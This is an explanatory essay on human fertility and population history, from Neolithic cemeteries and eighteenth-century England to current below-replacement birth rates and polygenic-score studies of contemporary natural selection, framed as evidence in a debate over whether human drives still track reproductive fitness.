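The best evidence that early farmers had more children comes from cemeteries. In *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, Bocquet-Appel (2008) examined skeletons of people aged 5 or over from 133 sites in the northern hemisphere and calculated the share aged 5 to 19. This share rose sharply after farming began. The rise mainly reflects more births rather than a higher risk of dying young, because a population with a high birth rate has many young people, so a larger share of its dead are young.

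*When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman. In the 2008 estimates, fertility rose from 5.2 to 7.2 births over about a thousand years, while the share of girls surviving to the average age of childbearing fell from 39% to 28.5%. Both combinations give almost exactly one surviving daughter:

$$5.2 \times 0.49 \times 0.394 \approx 1.0 \qquad 7.2 \times 0.49 \times 0.285 \approx 1.0$$

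This match follows from Bocquet-Appel's assumption of zero growth, which he used to calculate survival. Skeletons give no direct measure of how mortality changed, but he has good reason to think it rose. If 39% of girls had still survived when women were having 7.2 births, the population would have multiplied more than 100,000-fold in the next thousand years. He suggests that villages exposed children to dirty water, human waste and diseases from livestock, and that actual growth was about 0.1–0.2% a year.

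Bocquet-Appel argues that women had more children because farming left them with more spare energy. A woman who breastfeeds usually doesn't conceive again until she has spent several months taking in more energy than she uses. Farmers' wives walked less than foraging women, spent less time carrying small children, and ate more wheat, lentils and maize, so they could conceive again sooner. The Agta, foragers in the Philippines, show a similar pattern today. *Demography of grandmothering* reports 7.7 births for mothers in settled camps, who grow more of their food, and 6.6 for those who move around.

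There is little sign that farmers wanted children more or had more sex. Bocquet-Appel compares customs of sexual abstinence after a birth in 201 societies that ethnographers have described. About 45% of the settled farming societies expected couples to abstain for a year or longer, compared with 25% of the mobile foragers. These are recent societies, so early farmers may have had different customs. But this evidence suggests that farming raised fertility despite longer abstinence after births.

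Farmers also spread into new land and found ways to get more food from the land they had. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled a farming population that settles an empty area. Birth and death rates stay constant while there is surplus food, sometimes for many generations. Then hunger quickly raises deaths and lowers births, and growth stops. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that farming societies often gained new "headroom" before they reached such a limit, through better techniques, trade, or investment in mills and draft animals. This would explain why the world's population kept rising after farming began, but only slowly.

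### England, where couples married earlier

In eighteenth-century England, the population grew mainly because people had more children. It grew very little between 1681 and 1731, but by 1820 it was growing by 1.5% a year, the fastest rate in English history. Many historians had credited falling mortality, but Wrigley (1985), in *Population Growth*, presents evidence that rising births contributed more, based on research he did with Roger Schofield and other colleagues.

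England had no census before 1801, so historians estimated its earlier population from church records. They took monthly totals of baptisms, burials and marriages from about 400 parishes, corrected them for events that went unrecorded, and worked backwards from a later census. For some parishes, they also linked entries by name to reconstruct families, which gave them ages at marriage.

Between the 1680s and 1820, the number of daughters a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years rose by almost 50%, from a little over 2.0 to nearly 3.0. That corresponds to an increase from about four births to about six. Life expectancy rose by just over 20%, from 32 years to 39. If we use life expectancy as a rough substitute for the share of girls who survive, the growth equation gives

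$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.5 + \ln 1.22} \approx 0.67$$

so births account for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Wrigley's more careful calculation gives two-thirds or more. For mortality alone to explain the acceleration, it would have had to improve as much between 1680 and 1820 as it did between 1820 and the end of the Second World War.

Married women had children at much the same rate as before, but they were married for more of their childbearing years. Women's average age at first marriage fell from about 26.5 to 23.5, and the share who never married fell from perhaps 15% to 7%. Reid and Davenport (2025), in *Reconsidering the drivers of population change*, report Wrigley's final estimate that rising fertility accounted for 64% of the growth from 1750 to 1870 and falling mortality for 36%. Contrary to his earlier account, they think that births within marriage also increased somewhat,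 because mothers were healthier and more of them survived.

This is good evidence for Cannell. People wanted to marry, and when more of them could, they had more children, though the immediate cause was a change in circumstances. Marriages had long been more common in good economic times, and Reid and Davenport suggest that the growing economy and the loss of some kinds of work for single women both encouraged marriage. But Razzell doubts that real incomes rose in the eighteenth century. If they didn't, the shift towards earlier marriage would be harder to explain.

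England also had fewer than six million people in 1750, less than 1% of the world's population, so it cannot account for much of the global increase. But fertility rose as mortality fell in several low-income countries in the twentieth century too, which Reid and Davenport compare to England.

### The world since 1900

In 1900, life expectancy worldwide was a little over 30 years. It reached 46 by 1950 and is now about 74, according to Statistics Times. Some of the fastest gains came after the Second World War. In Asia, life expectancy rose by about 15 years between the early 1950s and early 1970s.

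Heuveline (1999), in *The Global and Regional Impact of Mortality and Fertility Transitions, 1950–2000*, estimated how much these gains added to the world's population, which rose from 2.5 billion to 6 billion in those fifty years. If death rates had stayed at their 1950 levels, the population in 2000 would have been a quarter smaller, about 4.5 billion. But women were also having fewer children, and by 2000 this had almost cancelled the effect of lower mortality. If neither birth rates nor death rates had changed after 1950, the population in 2000 would have been within 1% of the actual figure.

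Does this mean that falling mortality wasn't responsible for the growth? It means that the gap between births and deaths was already large in 1950. Women were having about five children each, which is no more than the cemetery estimates for people living just before farming. With a life expectancy of 46, about two-thirds of girls lived to the average age of childbearing. The equations then give

$$R \approx 5 \times 0.49 \times 0.67 \approx 1.6 \qquad r \approx \frac{\ln 1.6}{28} \approx 1.7\%$$

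and the actual growth rate that year was 1.74%. Five births with only 40% survival would have left the population stable. Better survival had therefore opened the gap before 1950, and further improvements kept it open for decades while fertility fell.

Longer lives also increase the population in a way that has little to do with reproduction. In a stable population, the number of people alive equals the number of births per year multiplied by life expectancy. With 130 million births a year, a life expectancy of 46 gives about 6 billion people, and one of 74 gives about 9.6 billion. Some of the extra people are children who will later have children of their own, but many are past childbearing age. A woman who lives to 85 instead of 60 is counted in the population for another 25 years, but she leaves no more copies of her genes unless she helps her relatives raise more children.

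### Why did people make these improvements?

Reid and Davenport attribute the fall in English deaths after 1870 to cleaner towns, better food and housing, and medical advances. Many other countries adopted these improvements quickly, along with newer ones. Vaccines prevented smallpox, measles and diphtheria, antibiotics cured pneumonia and infected wounds, and insecticides killed the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Synthetic fertiliser greatly increased harvests, and perhaps half of the people alive today depend on it for food.

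*Pathways of Density Dependence and Natural Selection in Modern Humans* (DeLong, 2024) describes the effect of technology in ecological terms. Shortages and disease usually slow a growing population. Humans postponed this slowdown because their economies grew along with their numbers, and their total energy use grew at least as fast as the population. DeLong thinks the very rapid growth of the early twentieth century required the usual limits to relax.

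People had many reasons for making these changes. London built its main sewers after the stench of the Thames disrupted Parliament in the summer of 1858. Most of the politicians who approved the sewers thought that bad air caused cholera. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed synthetic fertiliser with money from BASF, a chemical company that hoped to sell it. Germany used the same process to make explosives in the First World War. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after a mould contaminated one of his bacterial cultures. Allied governments paid for mass production during the Second World War, largely to treat wounded soldiers.

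These examples support TekhneMakre's objection that people build technology for their own reasons. If the population grew because engineers and chemists removed what had been killing people, its size reflects their technology and is very weak evidence about human reproductive drives.

### Survival is part of fitness

Cannell's side argues, with good reason, that it is wrong to separate survival from reproduction, as the objection does. Only surviving offspring count toward fitness, so fear of death and love of one's children serve it just as sexual desire does. Disgust at the smell of sewage probably evolved too, because it kept our ancestors away from infection.

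Under ancestral conditions, keeping children alive may have mattered more than having many. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* discusses the suggestion that differences in child survival were the main cause of differences in reproductive success throughout human evolution, because women had similar numbers of births. For example, if a woman has six births and 35% of her children survive, raising survival to 45% adds as many surviving children as 1.7 extra births would.

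Better survival also explains why humans can outgrow chimpanzees, as more humans live to adulthood and through their fertile years. Gurven and Davison calculate that a female chimpanzee who lived through all her fertile years would have about 7.3 births, compared with 6.0 for a woman in the small-scale societies. (The chimpanzee figure is high partly because mothers soon conceive again after an infant dies.) But few female chimpanzees live that long, so most have far fewer births. Gurven and Davison credit humans' better survival partly to sharing food between generations, dividing up work and teaching the young. Evolved feelings towards relatives and friends surely help people do these things.

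But parental love, like the other drives, is much older than the population growth, so it can't explain why the population grew when it did. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* describes the hypothesis that, in traditional societies, most of the risk to children is beyond their parents' control because it comes from germs, poor sanitation, failed harvests and violence. Parents could do much more once other people had discovered what caused infections. Love motivated them to boil the water or take a child to be vaccinated, but their ancestors, who also loved their children, hadn't known to do either.

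### What did people do with the extra surviving children?

Both sides can accept that evolved motives helped to lower death rates, so we can learn more about those motives from how parents responded when more of their children survived. If people's desires closely tracked fitness, parents would have had at least as many births as before and ended up with more descendants. At first, many did keep having large families, which is why populations grew, but later they had fewer births.

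After 1870, large numbers of English couples began to limit births. Reid and Davenport say that couples at first relied on abstinence and withdrawal, which had also been available to their ancestors. Over the next sixty years or so, fertility fell faster than mortality. By the 1930s, life expectancy had reached about 60, and women were having just over two children each. At that level of survival, five births per woman would have meant more than two surviving daughters on average, but women had about one.

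The same thing has since happened across the world. With 94% of girls surviving, five births per woman would leave 2.3 surviving daughters, and the population would more than double each generation. Women now average about 2.2 births, which leaves 1.0 surviving daughters. The fall in births has therefore offset nearly all of the improvement in survival. The population grew mainly because births fell later than deaths did.

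*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reviews societies that have not yet been through the demographic transition and finds little evidence that limiting births to improve children's prospects maximises fitness. Parents with small families can give each child more food, attention and education, and those children might go on to have more children themselves. Large families often do reduce each child's chance of survival, but rarely by enough to give smaller families higher fitness. For example, if half the children survive in families of six and 45% survive in families of eight, the smaller families have 3.0 survivors on average and the larger ones have 3.6.

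Small families are even harder to justify in this way where almost every child survives. DeLong calls the evolutionary benefits of low fertility unclear or contested, and thinks people are probably having fewer children in exchange for other things they value. These may include more time and education for each child, but also better health, work, travel or leisure for the parents.

Cannell could point out that people who have about two children today are doing as well as their ancestors, since one surviving daughter per woman was normal for most of human history. But deaths kept the ancestral average that low, while people in rich countries stop having children when they could raise more. Perhaps parents have always wanted two or three surviving children, and used to have six only because they expected some to die.

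The Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and grow crops, are hard to reconcile with a fixed target of this kind. In Gurven and Davison's data, they had 9.2 births per woman and a life expectancy of about 43, and their population grew 3.8% a year, which implies nearly three surviving daughters per woman. English couples in the 1930s had the same evolved drives, as well as food and medicine that the Tsimane lacked, but chose to have about a quarter as many children.

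## Does the recent fall in birth rates undo the record?

The fall in birth rates has not yet reduced the number of humans, and it probably won't for at least another thirty years or so. But it has almost ended growth from one generation to the next, and it may soon make each generation smaller than the one before. Whether this damages the argument from human numbers depends on whether that argument requires a large population, a growing one, or people who have about as many children as they could raise.

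### World fertility is close to replacement

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition as of October 2026, puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman in 2024. In its central projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers now put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

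More than 70% of people live in the 121 countries and territories where fertility is at or below replacement (Population Reference Bureau data for 2026, reported in BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*). Replacement is about 2.1 births per woman only where few children die, so Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, calculate a separate replacement rate for each country. If 88% of girls survive to childbearing age, for example, women need about 2.3 births each to replace themselves.

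The Global Burden of Disease project, which tracks health and population worldwide, forecasts a steeper fall than the UN does. Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, estimate that women averaged 2.23 births in 2021 and forecast 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100. Future global fertility depends heavily on sub-Saharan Africa, where women still averaged 4.6 births in 2017. An older paper from the same project, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, forecasts that fertility there will fall below replacement in 2063.

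The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they take the UN's figure of 2.23 births per woman for 2026 and correct it using recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. This gives at most 2.19, below the 2.20 they estimate the world needs for replacement.

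Nobody can measure world fertility that precisely. Engelman (2026) points out in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics* that only about a quarter of countries have held a census since the pandemic began in 2020, and that Nigeria's last one was about twenty years ago. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that the exact year is uncertain. In an earlier interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde dated the crossing to 2023.

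The downward trend in fertility is much clearer than the date when population will peak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found a separate downward trend in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off. Fertility in 2025 was 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that women in 37 countries with recent data had 9.3% fewer babies than the UN had projected. If these trends continue, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, which is close to the UN's low scenario.

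They also find that the steepest falls are in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less education, so wealth alone can't explain them. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to remain childless. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), puts more weight on birth control, which may take decades to have its full effect.

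### Why the population is still growing

A population can keep growing long after fertility falls to replacement, because past growth has left it with many more young people than old ones. Demographers call this population momentum.

Suppose women in a country have been having two surviving daughters each, so that there are 100 women of grandmothers' age, 200 of mothers' age and 400 girls, or 700 in all. The girls grow up and have only one surviving daughter each, as do their daughters. After one generation, the 100 oldest women have died, leaving 200 grandmothers, 400 mothers and 400 girls, for a total of 1,000. After another generation there are 400 in each group, and the total stops rising at 1,200. The population has grown by 71% even though the last two generations of mothers only replaced themselves.

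The UN expects momentum from a young age structure to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, which is 79% of the projected population increase. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. Of the 121 countries and territories at or below replacement fertility, 58 will have more people in 2050 than now. India is one of them, because about a quarter of its people are under 15.

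Most of the growth still to come therefore results from how many children people had in the past. The world will probably have over a billion more people in 2050 than today, but that won't show that people then are replacing themselves.

Momentum also delays the effect of a recovery in birth rates. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, describes a simulation in which fertility in every country below replacement immediately rises to replacement and stays there. By 2100, the world has only 17% more people than in the UN's baseline. Total population is therefore a slow and insensitive measure of current reproductive behavior, whether birth rates rise or fall.

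### What would happen if birth rates stayed low?

The equation for surviving daughters shows how quickly low fertility adds up. With 1.5 births per woman, about the European rate, and 97% of girls surviving to childbearing age,

$$R \approx 1.5 \times 0.49 \times 0.97 \approx 0.71 \qquad 0.71^{10} \approx 0.03$$

Each generation is 71% as large as the one before, so after ten generations only about 3% of the starting number remains. Today's 130 million births a year would by then have fallen to about four million.

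The table repeats the calculation for other rates. For the United States and East Asia, it uses the same figures as *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024).

| Births per woman | Surviving daughters per woman | Generations to halve | Left after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 (United States, 2020) | 0.79 | 2.9 | 9% |
| 1.5 (Europe) | 0.71 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 1.2 (East Asia) | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.4% |
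| 0.87 (Thailand, 2025) | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.01% |

Another ten generations at the European rate would leave about 0.1%. If the total population shrank by the same proportion, eight billion people would become fewer than ten million. Twenty generations of European birth rates would undo nearly all the growth of the previous 400 generations.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, have done most to draw attention to this possibility, including in a book for general readers, *After the Spike* (2025). With two co-authors, they projected the population of every country beyond 2100, where the UN's projections end. From then on in their model, each country's fertility moves by 3% every five years towards a single worldwide rate, while life expectancy rises to 100. If the worldwide rate is 1.2, the population falls below one billion by 2340 and halves again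 in the next forty years.

They tried several fertility rates, up to 1.8, and in every case the world has many billions of people only briefly. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If fertility never recovers, only about 26 billion more will be born, so four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. Geruso and Spears (2023) had argued in *With a Whimper* that even a fairly minor disaster could wipe out the small population that remained.

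A recovery in birth rates to replacement level would stop the decline, but the population's eventual size would depend heavily on when the recovery began. Spears and colleagues find that the population stabilises at about eight billion if the recovery begins in 2125, and at between two and four billion if it begins fifty years later.

Spears and colleagues call these scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and any curve that runs for centuries deserves caution. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to two thousand years of population growth and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked three years after they published it. A blog post, *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), objects more specifically to Geruso and Spears, arguing that natural selection for a stronger desire for children would raise fertility long before humanity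 was in danger.

So far, though, almost no country whose fertility has fallen below replacement has climbed back above it for long. Spears and colleagues also cite other demographers' estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250. They chose 1.8 as their highest fertility rate because it was Mexico's at the time, but by 2025 Mexico's rate had fallen to about 1.5.

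This evidence does not show that low fertility is likely to cause extinction. But the argument from human numbers requires the population to stay large, and present birth rates, if they continued, would end that abundance within a few centuries. Anyone who assumes the abundance will last is therefore predicting that people's behaviour will change.

### Could small families pay off later?

Fitness takes more than one generation to measure, so a small family might still leave more descendants if its better-educated children have large families. Inherited wealth might also keep the family alive through a famine that kills poorer people. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many of the early studies of this idea were purely theoretical, and most behavioural ecologists have assumed that people in industrial societies don't maximise their fitness.

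The benefit would have to be large. If a couple has two children instead of four, each child must leave twice as many descendants as each of the four would have left, just to break even.

The best test comes from a Swedish study that Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published in 2012. It followed about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. Swedish records link them to their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so the researchers could check whether people who had small families, or who were better off, had descendants who were more successful, and whether they had more descendants.

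People with fewer children had descendants who did better at school and earned more. This advantage persisted across the four generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013), which used the same cohort, describes the disadvantage of growing up with many siblings as a common finding in rich countries. But the children of small families did not have enough extra children to make up for their parents having fewer. The number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants they had later on.

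The study covers only four generations, a short time in evolution, and many of the great-grandchildren were too young to have children. Parents weren't assigned their family sizes at random, so something else about people who have few children may explain part of their descendants' success. Twentieth-century Sweden also had a generous welfare state and no famine or war on its soil, so the study couldn't test whether wealth saves a family line in a catastrophe. But for small families to leave more descendants in the long run, catastrophes would have to kill the descendants of large families at a much higher rate, and often enough to offset a lead that grows in every generation without one.

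Having fewer births makes more sense where resources are short and many children die. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a woman's fitness than the one before, because a smaller share of her children survived to have families of their own. This did not happen among landowning families. In modern Sweden, the descendants of richer families gained most from small family size, and the gains were in money and education.

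*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations for low fertility. Two of the best known treat it as a failure to maximise fitness. One is that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The other is that parents evolved to invest in their children's skills, and in a wage economy this investment has no natural stopping point, because a parent can always pay for another year of education.

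According to the second explanation, love of one's children helped people leave descendants when the main danger was that a child would starve, but now leads many parents to have fewer children. That love hasn't weakened, and the children benefit from it, but it no longer promotes reproduction as it once did.

### Which kind of fall matters?

On their If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with more technology, humans would probably make even fewer copies of their genes. They observe that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they enjoy, such as tasty food or sex without pregnancy. They expect further inventions to weaken the link between human desires and reproduction even more. Cannell replies that what counts is humans' reproductive record to date.

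A fall in the number of people would be the strongest evidence against Cannell's argument, but it hasn't happened, and it would have to be enormous. Even if the population fell to one billion by 2340, as in the scenario with 1.2 births per woman, there would still be over 2,000 people for every chimpanzee alive today. If failure means extinction or near-extinction, humans won't fail for centuries even if fertility stays very low. But Cannell can't claim that current trends will make humans the most successful species ever unless he expects birth rates to recover.

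A fall in the rate of growth is weaker evidence. The rate has been falling since 1963, but the population has more than doubled in that time. Neither side's main claim depends on the slowdown. But anyone who treats rapid growth as proof that human drives work well should also treat the end of growth as a sign that they are working less well. If the growth was mostly due to falling death rates and is weak evidence about human drives, then slower growth alone is weak evidence too.

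Yudkowsky and Soares cite falling birth rates in support of their view, but most of the fall since the nineteenth century only offset the fall in deaths. Women today have about as many surviving daughters as their distant ancestors did. A fall that affects everyone equally also doesn't change any allele's share of the gene pool. To support their view, they need to show a widening gap between the number of children people could raise and the number they have.

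That gap has become very large. A whole population can average about nine births per woman, as the Tsimane of Bolivia do. At present levels of child survival, nine births would give a woman more than four surviving daughters, but the average woman has one. Ancient foragers had much less room to improve, because food was limited and an extra birth often endangered the children they already had.

Cannell could object that the potential is imaginary, since a population that quadrupled every generation would soon run out of food. That limit applies to the whole species, but a single couple in Singapore could raise six children without straining the world's food supply, and their alleles would become more common because their neighbours have so few children. Singapore's government has committed nearly S$7 billion to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, according to Aris,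 yet the fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025.

The gap supports the claim that human motives no longer track fitness closely, and would do so even if the population stayed at ten billion forever. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about technology in general. Fertiliser and vaccines let people make billions more copies of their genes, and fertility treatment has given millions of couples children they couldn't otherwise have had. But English couples began having smaller families in the 1870s using little more than abstinence and withdrawal. The effect of a technology depends on whether it removes an obstacle to having children or gives people an alternative they prefer.

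Future inventions could therefore raise birth rates, for instance by letting women have children later in life or making childcare much cheaper. People surveyed in rich countries usually say the ideal family has two or three children, more than most of them have. Technology that gave everyone the family they wanted might bring many countries back to replacement level, though their birth rates would still be less than a third of the Tsimane's.

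## Which genes and traits is selection favouring in people today?

In the rich countries that geneticists have studied, selection is slowly favouring alleles associated with having children young and acting against alleles associated with long schooling and high earnings. Researchers learn this by comparing people within one population. Their results suggest that today some of the things people strive for tend to reduce how many descendants they leave, and this is clearer for women than for men.

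### How to measure selection in living people

Researchers first calculate each person's relative lifetime reproductive success, which is their number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year. If that average is two, someone with three children scores 1.5 and someone with none scores 0. Using a separate average for each birth year keeps younger people from appearing less fit just because people their age had smaller families.

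The next step is to fit a straight line that relates this value to a trait:

$$\frac{n_i}{\bar{n}} = \alpha + \beta z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $n_i$ is person $i$'s number of children, $\bar{n}$ is the average for their birth year, and $z_i$ is their trait value, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the effect of everything else on family size. If the slope $\beta$ is −0.03, people one standard deviation above the mean have about 3% fewer children than average.

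The slope also predicts how much a trait's average will change in the next generation. In the Price equation, unequal reproduction changes the average by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. A trait measured in standard deviations has a variance of 1, so the slope equals this covariance. A slope of −0.03 therefore predicts that the average will fall by 0.03 standard deviations if children fully resemble their parents. Children don't fully resemble their parents in height or schooling, so researchers multiply the slope by the trait's heritability.

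DNA makes this correction unnecessary. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many alleles, often at about a million sites. To build one for education, geneticists test each site in hundreds of thousands of people to see whether one allele is slightly more common among those with more schooling. They can then score anyone else by adding up that person's alleles, weighted by those differences. On average, a child's score is midway between its parents' scores. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) add in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* that infant deaths are now so rare that the number of births very closely approximates fitness.

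An allele that happens to be common in a region where people have large families will spread, even if it has no effect on family size.

### How much room does selection have?

Selection can't change a population in which everyone has the same number of children. In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed a measure of how much selection could change one, now called the opportunity for selection, $I$. It is the variance in the number of children divided by the square of the mean. In one generation, selection can shift the average of any trait or score by at most $\sqrt{I}$ standard deviations.

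People can differ in their number of offspring because some die young or because the survivors have families of different sizes. If a share $s$ of newborns reach adulthood, and those who do have $m$ children on average with variance $V$, then

$$I = \frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{V}{s\,m^2}$$

The first term comes from early deaths and the second from differences in family size. The figures below use survival rates and family sizes like those in earlier sections, with invented but reasonable variances.

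| | Survive to adulthood | Children per adult | Variance | $I$ from early deaths | $I$ from family size | Total $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many births, many deaths | 35% | 6 | 9 | 1.86 | 0.71 | 2.57 |
| Few births, few deaths | 97% | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Selection once acted mainly through child deaths, but the fall in those deaths has almost eliminated this source. Differences in family size still allow plenty of selection, partly because one extra child makes a bigger relative difference when the average is two than when it is six. In a rich country today, an allele spreads almost entirely by affecting whether people have children, how many they have and when they start.

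### Selection for an early start

*Natural selection in a contemporary human population* (Byars, Ewbank and colleagues, 2010) was one of the first studies to forecast human evolution from present-day births. It used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed the health of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. Byars and colleagues looked for traits associated with having more children, then estimated how strongly women inherit them. The sample was 2,238 women, according to a Carl Zimmer essay quoted in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2009). Shorter, heavier women had more children, and so did women who had their first child early or reached menopause late.

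By 2409, selection is predicted to make Framingham women only 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier than they would otherwise have been. Douglas Ewbank, the team's demographer, told Time that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out such changes.

Selection on the timing of births is much stronger. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the national population register to study Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Each standard deviation of delay in the first birth lowered relative reproductive success by 0.30 among mothers with only primary education and by 0.14 among those with higher education. Mothers who had their last child later had more children in every education group. Much of this is because a woman who has children from age 20 to 40 has time for more births than one who has them from 30 to 35.

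Selection favoured having a first child early throughout the period, but Estonians didn't consistently move in that direction. Women's age at first birth fell until the generation born in 1965, then rose. Under Soviet rule, couples with a child had a better chance of getting a state flat, which may have kept people starting families early. Among women with higher education, the average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. The least educated parents would have gained the most fitness from continuing to have children later in life, but they were typically the first to stop.

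These Estonian results are about behaviour, not genes. They show which timing went with more children, but selection on timing can change the next generation only if the differences are inherited.

### Alleles linked to schooling are becoming rarer

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), the economist Jonathan Beauchamp tested for selection using DNA from people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. They were participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a representative survey of older Americans. He calculated their genetic scores for education, height, body mass index, schizophrenia, cholesterol and blood glucose, and for women also age at first menstruation. Selection favoured lower education scores in both sexes and, on weaker evidence, later first menstruation in women. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing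 schooling by about 1.5 months per generation.

A larger study in Iceland supports his result. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, examined 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, using a nearly complete national genealogy to count their children. They built the education score from studies of other countries, so Icelanders' own schooling didn't influence it. Women whose score was one standard deviation above the mean had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer. Among parents, women with this score had their first child about seven months later, and men about five months later.

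Icelandic women in the study averaged 2.84 children and men 2.73, so the slopes are about −0.030 and −0.020. Each parent contributes half of a child's DNA, so the expected fall per generation is the average of the two, 0.025 standard deviations. High scorers also have their children later, which slows their contribution to the next generation. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues predicted a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

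They then checked whether the score had actually fallen, using 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. It had, but the raw data overstated the decline. People with high scores live longer, so among Icelanders born before 1940, high scorers were more likely to still be alive to give DNA. Among those born from 1940 onwards, the score fell by 0.012 per decade, which is close to the prediction given the margin of error.

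A stretch of chromosome 17 occurs in two orientations, one of which is associated with slightly less schooling and a slightly smaller skull capacity. Icelanders who carry that orientation have more children on average and have them earlier, so natural selection favours it.

### What the change amounts to in months

Kong and colleagues' result is in standard deviations of a score, but we can convert it into schooling. A fall of 0.010 per decade is about 0.03 per generation. The score explained 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, so its correlation with schooling is the square root of that, and schooling had a standard deviation of about 3.5 years:

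$$0.03 \times \sqrt{0.0374} \times 3.5 \text{ years} \approx 0.02 \text{ years}$$

That is about a week per generation. But the score captures only some of the relevant alleles. If all of them together account for a share $h^2$ of the variation in schooling, and if selection acts on the missing ones in the same way, the true effect is $h^2/0.0374$ times as large. The correction is this large because the full set of alleles changes more than the score does, and each unit of that change affects schooling more. With $h^2$ between 20% and 40%, the loss is between 1.3 and 2.6 months per generation, which is consistent with Beauchamp's estimate of 1.5 months.

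Meanwhile, schooling rose by roughly two years per generation, so that Americans born in 1951 had about six more years of it than those born in 1876. Better and cheaper schools, and jobs that rewarded education, raised schooling more than fifteen times as much as selection lowered it. *When genes and environment disagree* (Courtiol, Tropf and Mills, 2016) is a commentary on Beauchamp's study.

The individual slopes are also tiny compared with the maximum that $I$ allows. If $I$ is about 0.55, a slope of 0.03 means the education score accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences between people in relative reproductive success.

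### Selection on health and behaviour

Selection is acting on many scores besides the one for education. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 scores for 409,629 British people of European descent. They used data from UK Biobank, a research project whose volunteers gave DNA and answered questions about their lives. The number of children was available for 348,595 people old enough to have finished, or nearly finished, having them.

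Selection was clearly acting on 23 of the 33 scores. It favoured alleles linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, heart disease, a higher body mass index and starting to smoke at a young age, and worked against those linked to more education and better health. The same pattern appeared in the previous generation, whose family sizes the pair worked out from each volunteer's number of siblings.

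The typical slope was about seven times as large in the poorest households as in the richest, and about three and a half times as large among people who left school earliest as among those who stayed longest. It was also larger among people who weren't living with a partner and among those who had had more than three sexual partners.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards repeated the analysis with 68 scores and 8,827 white Americans from the survey that Beauchamp had used. Only five scores gave clear results individually. Selection favoured the alleles for ADHD and for having ever smoked, and worked against those for education, good health and a late first birth. Across all 68 scores, the higher a score's correlation with schooling, the more selection worked against it, with a correlation of −0.83. This correlation was weaker when they used siblings to study the previous generation (−0.32) and grandchildren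 to study the next (−0.43).

They also corrected for noise in the scores, much as in the Icelandic calculation above. Most of the corrected changes were between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations per generation, and several health traits changed as much as education did. A change of 0.1 would put about 54% of the new generation below their parents' average. They estimate that performance on cognitive tests falls by about 0.6 IQ points per generation, but say this figure "can only be considered a guess".

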